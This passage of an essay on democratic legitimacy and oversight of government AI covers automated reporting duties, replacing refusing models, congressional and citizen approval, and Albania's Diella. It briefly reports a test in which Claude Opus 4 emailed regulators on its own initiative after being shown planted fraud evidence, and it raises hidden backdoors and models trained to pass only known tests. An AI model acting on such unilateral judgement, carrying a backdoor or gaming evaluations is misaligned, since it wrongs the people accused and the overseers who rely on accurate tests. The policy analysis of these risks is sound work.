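A system that decides for itself when to report its superiors will accuse many innocent people. Suppose the agency issues 10,000 internal instructions a year, of which ten are unlawful. If the software reports 60% of the unlawful ones and 1% of the rest, it sends about 106 reports, only six of which describe a real abuse. If it sends them to a newspaper, the other hundred could expose claimants' records or legitimate secrets without revealing any abuse.

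People can also deceive such a system. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes how testers gave Opus 4 access to email, told it to act boldly and showed it invented evidence of fraud in a drug trial. Opus 4 emailed federal regulators. Someone who wanted to embarrass a minister could plant a forged memo in the same way. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgment is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

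A narrower duty to report would avoid much of this. The law could list events that the software must always report, such as a refused instruction, a disabled safeguard or a raised cap on debt notices. The software would not have to judge anyone's motives, and the report could give the date, the rule and the official responsible without including any claimant's file. Cleared staff on a legislative committee could then request the details. Lawfare also suggests using separate AI systems to audit government ones without revealing sensitive information.

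Someone still has to read the reports and be willing to act on them. Lawfare lists the mass firing of inspectors general, the executive branch's internal watchdogs, among the recent strains on American checks and balances. Automatic reports should therefore go to legislators of both parties as well as to officials the president can dismiss.

### Replacing the system that refuses

When Nixon replaced an IRS commissioner who had resisted him, the new commissioner resisted too. A government can replace software more easily than an official, and it can test the new software first. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced it was suspending access to Anthropic's models, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Defense Department, which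 had built Claude into more of its work, gave itself up to six months to stop using it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

An owner can also retrain a model or change its instructions, and outsiders may not notice. One question raised in Lawfare is how Congress and the public could be confident that a government system has no "backdoors" that would make it act lawlessly under certain conditions. The law could require an agency to notify the legislature before it changes or replaces a model, and require the new version to refuse the same unlawful orders in tests run by an outside body. The testers would have to keep some of those orders secret, or the owner could train the model to refuse only the orders it knew would be tested.

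Suppliers could become too powerful if governments could not replace them. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system on which a government depends could become a tool of blackmail. But if the government can replace a supplier in a week, that supplier's refusal gives the public little protection. A statute that required every supplier to refuse the same requests would ease this problem. Legislators would choose the limits, and a government could not escape them by switching to a model that refuses less. To enforce the statute, inspectors would still need to be able to check that the agency was running the model that had passed the tests.

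## Who must authorise automated government

Democratic legitimacy determines whether legislators have a better claim than a supplier or a defence secretary to set limits for government software. A decision is democratically legitimate when citizens have reason to accept it because of who authorised it, how officials reached it and what it achieves.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' say in a decision, mostly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve citizens. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made, including how open and competent the process is and whether anyone answers for it.

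The warehouse worker whose four-weekly payslip the benefits agency's software misread could object to her refusal on all three grounds.

| Source | Question about the refusal | Where the agency fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did people whom voters can remove choose the rule? | Parliament set the $400 weekly limit, but a programmer decided how to read payslips |
| Throughput | Can she learn the reasons and have someone independent correct them? | The letter leaves out the $600 a week that the software calculated |
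| Output | Does money reach the people who qualify? | She earns $300 a week and gets nothing |

Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. For example, citizens may tolerate an unelected central bank that keeps inflation low. Throughput is different because people hardly notice a good procedure, but a bad one makes them doubt everything else. If Schmidt is right, the agency can't make up for a secretive appeals process by lowering its error rate.

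### The case for letting software decide

Supporters of automation usually argue from results. If caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong and software gets 2% wrong, automating a million claims a year spares 20,000 people a wrong decision. If a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour, spending twenty minutes reading each of those claims costs about $13 million a year, which the agency could spend on benefits instead. Even Green, a critic of most government algorithms, cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although many of those in use have had high error rates.

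Supporters also make an argument from input, though less often. Nobody elected the 167 caseworkers, and if each reads the statute differently, claimants get their caseworker's policy instead of parliament's. The Dutch grants officers who paid women less, for example, had no mandate to do so. Software that applies the $400 limit identically in every town carries out the voters' decision more faithfully.

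Anyone who wants people to decide every claim therefore has to justify the extra errors to 20,000 claimants, which seems hard to do when a decision is arithmetic under a clear rule.

### What accuracy cannot settle

Greater accuracy helps less with the fraud score. Suppose that lowering the cut-off from 15 to 14 sends another 10,000 claims a year to investigators, who find fraud in 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 claimants are honest but have to wait. A better model could improve these numbers, but no model can establish how many honest people should wait for each cheat the agency catches. Voters will disagree about that, so someone who answers to them should decide it in public.

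Being right does not give anyone the authority to rule. The philosopher David Estlund asks people who want experts to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was addressing the problem that if political questions have better and worse answers, the people who are better at finding the good ones seem to have a claim to rule. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) extends this problem to algorithms. It uses "algocracy" more broadly than Livermore does, for any system of government that algorithms structure and constrain. Danaher argues that as algorithms get better at finding good answers, the reasons to defer to them grow, and citizens become less able to understand or take part in the decisions that bind them.

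Danaher sees two possible responses and doubts both. A society could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but it would give up the better results they produce. Or it could try to help people follow the decisions, for instance with human reviewers or more interpretable models, but much of the algorithms' advantage comes from finding patterns that people can't follow.

Danaher may expect too much understanding from citizens. Even without automation, few voters could calculate their own pension, and nobody can inspect a caseworker's hunch. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) offers a more workable standard. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He argues that even power that serves good ends is in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-determination,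 so good results alone don't justify it. Whoever holds power must also have proper authority and follow a legitimate procedure. "Reasonably competent" members of the community must be able to establish that both conditions hold, but not every claimant has to understand the code.

Lazar gives the example of Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS score. Before such software, no individual could change bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Both definitions might be defensible and both scores accurate, but no voter or legislature authorised the executive to choose between them.

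On this view the agency owes an explanation to the public as well as to the warehouse worker. The public needs to know who approved the way the software reads payslips, and on what evidence. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which summarises Lazar's position, adds that the explanation must show that the training data are suitable evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. A fraud score might look accurate against the agency's records because it picks out towns where investigators have always searched hardest, but it would still be a bad reason to suspect anyone.

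Accuracy is a good reason to let software carry out a choice that someone with authority has made, such as what counts as income, but accuracy does not give the software's designers the right to make that choice themselves or to hide it.

### What people accept

Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept a decision, not whether they should. Hundreds of thousands of Australians paid money they did not owe under Robodebt, but the debts were still unlawful.

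Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of tax, welfare or bail decisions, made either by officials or with AI. When the description stressed efficiency, AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply in all three policy areas when the description mentioned that people could not assess how the AI decided, that the government could no longer do without it, or that nobody could challenge the result.

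Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains win support for wider use and the loss of control becomes apparent later. But a single survey can't show attitudes changing over years. People would probably also distrust a human office whose decisions nobody could challenge, so the sharp drop may not be specific to AI. The drop does suggest that people care about more than good results.

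In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to rate the three sources of legitimacy for EU decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated procedure and results about the same whether or not politicians used AI, but they tended to regard AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

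General reassurance about AI seems to do little to increase public support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy were better predictors of their attitudes.

Hearing from other citizens may have more effect. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display that shows those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions they disagreed with, and those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate. A tool like this could help people accept losing a fair vote, but it could equally help a government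 win acceptance for a bad decision.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The plan for AI to choose the winners of all government contracts drew attention around the world, but more than a year later it has not been carried out.

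Diella has no legal powers of its own as a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The presidential decree that approved the cabinet did not list Diella as a member and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree leaves an elected politician answerable for the system, which is better than leaving nobody answerable. But it gives the head of government control of a tool that he says will police his own government's contracts.

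Albania's government played a speech in parliament in which its AI-generated minister argued that the constitution does not mention chromosomes or flesh and blood (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. The opposition Democratic Party said it would challenge the appointment in the Constitutional Court (Periskopi, *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*).

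*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026 and that an IT expert saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. The court case concerns an actor who says she licensed her face and voice for the website assistant, but not for a minister. The government rejects her claim.

Rama has since described a more modest role for Diella, one that is much easier to defend than awarding contracts. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of its new procurement model, he says work on the electronic system is ready to begin. Diella would oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the assessment of bids, but people would still make the decisions. It would also draw on more than 40 public registers, so companies would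 no longer have to collect certificates before bidding.

Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that on August 26 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the scheme. The suspect contracts do not include Diella's development.

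The case exposes a weakness in Rama's original promise. Software can't take a bribe, but the people who write its criteria, maintain it or buy it can. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) warned that without independent watchdogs, patronage networks could work more efficiently behind an appearance of innovation. *Albania's AI minister*, an article by political scientists in The Loop, argues that the avatar's gender and folk costume help Albanians get used to rule by algorithm because they suggest purity in a political class dominated by men. If so, people would see the system as legitimate with little reason to.

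Diella's defenders also have evidence, though it mostly concerns ordinary reform. Rama says that procurement without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%, and that European assessors score Albania's procurement at 81 out of 100, the best in the region. Diella also won an innovation award in Dubai against more than 1,500 entries. None of this shows how Diella will affect tenders. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

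### Green's two stages

Albania announced its system and left the details for later. Green, whose survey found that rules on human review rarely cite evidence that it works, wants agencies to settle the details before they announce a system.

In the first stage, an agency writes a report to justify the system. The agency must check whether the use crosses a red line. Green thinks police facial recognition and predictive policing do, because critics object to harms that would persist, or even grow, if the software became more accurate. If the use is permissible, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust requires rigorous tests on the specific task, openness about the code and training data, and stricter standards where mistakes do more harm.

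| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with software where research shows it helps | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly software | Mainly people, with software where research shows it helps |

At the benefits agency, software could add up wages once staff had tested it on four-weekly payslips. People should decide whether someone who filed a form late was being dishonest, perhaps using software to gather the documents.

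When people and software work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. It would test this on members of the public and then on its own staff, launch the system only if both tests went well, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Before the first refusal went out, the twenty reviewers would have to show that they catch misread payslips.

The report also shifts responsibility to more senior officials. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blaming the detectives would have been harder if the chief had signed a public report in favour of the system.

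In the second stage, the agency must publish the report and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments that want surveillance technology must report on its uses and effects, discuss the report at a public meeting and win a city council vote. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

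Cambridge's procedure is much stronger because its councillors can refuse, whereas under notice and comment the agency makes the final decision, subject to review in court. Notice and comment also favours people who can pay for lawyers, as Bagley complained. If a million claims a year depend on a system, elected legislators should vote on it and treat the comments as evidence.

Neither model would work if the agency misdescribed its system, as the officials behind Robodebt did. An approval should therefore cover only the system described in the report and lapse if the agency runs a different one. Unlike the impact assessments that Canadian departments complete, Green's report would also let outsiders stop the project.

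### Asking Congress first

O'Keefe would require approval for fewer systems but hold each to stricter conditions. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which are functions that threaten constitutional order if the government abuses them and whose abuse is hard to remedy afterwards. Candidates include criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and the use of the military inside the United States.

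A statute would then prohibit AI in these functions by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular military from law enforcement without express authority. Congress would give advance approval to narrow AI systems that seem unlikely to displace many officials, and to testing and development. It would fund that work generously, so that agencies had something specific to propose and suppliers had a reason to take part.

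For anything else, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards and test results, and who could use it and for what. The proposal would also state which later changes were allowed, so that a security fix would not need a new vote but a riskier use would. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law authorising only that deployment. The law could require a small initial rollout, set an expiry date, or void the approval if a condition was broken. Officials who wilfully deployed an unapproved system, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

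The benefits agency could keep paying claims without Congress's approval, but it would probably need that approval for an AI agent that investigated suspected fraud and recommended prosecutions.

### Gridlock, party votes and lost capacity

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular, polarised and often unable to act. Gridlock usually favours the executive, since a president can carry on while Congress fails to agree on a limit. Under a default prohibition, gridlock would instead leave the work with human officials. That protects people from abuse, but it could also keep a well-tested tool from detectives looking for a kidnapped child. A guaranteed vote within, say, 90 days would reduce the delay. Automatic approval after 90 days would be a poor substitute, because a party could then approve a system by stalling.

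Party loyalty is a harder problem because a party that controls the presidency and both chambers could approve a system that suited its own leaders, and later majorities would struggle to undo it. The president who signed the law permitting the system could veto one that withdrew permission, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress also cannot keep the power to cancel a deployment by its own vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out such arrangements in 1983. O'Keefe mentions expiry dates as an option for particularly risky systems, but the difficulty of withdrawing permission is a reason to make them standard. If every approval expired a few months after the next congressional election, a new majority could end a deployment by declining to renew it.

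Congress also needs people who can judge a technical proposal. O'Keefe suggests a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. They would examine the executive's tests, run some of their own and let members try prototypes in a secure setting. Giving each party advisers it trusts makes sense, but the two staffs could write opposite reports. The shared experts should run the tests, so that both parties work from the same results even if they interpret them differently.

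An impatient administration could try to avoid a vote by calling its system narrow, or by "testing" it on real suspects for years. Homeland Security used the vagueness of "high-impact" in a similar way. Limiting the number of real cases in a test would make the second tactic harder.

For prosecutions and domestic intelligence, some loss of capacity seems justified, because a person the state wrongly targets can lose their liberty. The same procedure would suit benefit payments poorly, because claimants would have to wait for Congress to approve a system that could have paid them the same night.

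### Panels that organisers choose by lot

Legislators can't vote on every cut-off in every agency. A citizens' panel could help with choices such as how many honest claimants should wait so that investigators catch one more fraud. The organisers choose members by lot, as for a jury, and the panel hears from officials, claimants and experts over several days before making a recommendation.

In a 2021 study, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues asked two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, to weigh the accuracy of an AI system against its ability to explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for stroke diagnosis and kidney transplants, but valued explanations at least as highly for recruitment and the rehabilitation of young offenders. A survey question about trust in AI generally would not reveal this difference.

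A small panel can leave out whole groups. If foster carers make up 0.5% of claimants, a random panel of 40 claimants would include none of them 82% of the time (0.995⁴⁰), so the organisers would need to invite some as witnesses. An AI interviewer like Fulay's could collect thousands more accounts, but the agency under review should not write the summary. Voters can't remove panel members, so a panel should advise the legislature, not replace it. The law could require legislators to answer each recommendation in public.

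### Tools for courts and legislatures

Suppose a legislative office has ten analysts, who each spend 1,500 hours a year checking the benefits agency's changes to rules, thresholds and software. They can spend 30 hours on each change if the agency makes 500 a year, but only three hours if AI helps it make 5,000.

AI could also help the analysts work faster. As in a staged rollout, the office could run the old and new versions on the same claims, and software could sort the changes by how many results differed and which groups they affected. The analysts could then spend little time on a new font in the refusal letter and a week on a new way of reading payslips. O'Keefe suggests that AI systems might also produce some of the reports that Congress requires as a condition of approval.

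AI could also help courts find everyone affected by the same fault, and the Los Angeles trial suggests that it can help with routine legal checks. A judge should still decide what the law means, because if a court let software decide that, someone would have to authorise the court's software too.

Overseers also need tools that the government they oversee doesn't control. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", AI assistants for each of his party's members of parliament, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). An assistant from the prime minister's own project is poorly suited to checking him, and the announcement included none for the opposition. A legislature would do better to choose and pay for its own tools and give every member access to them.
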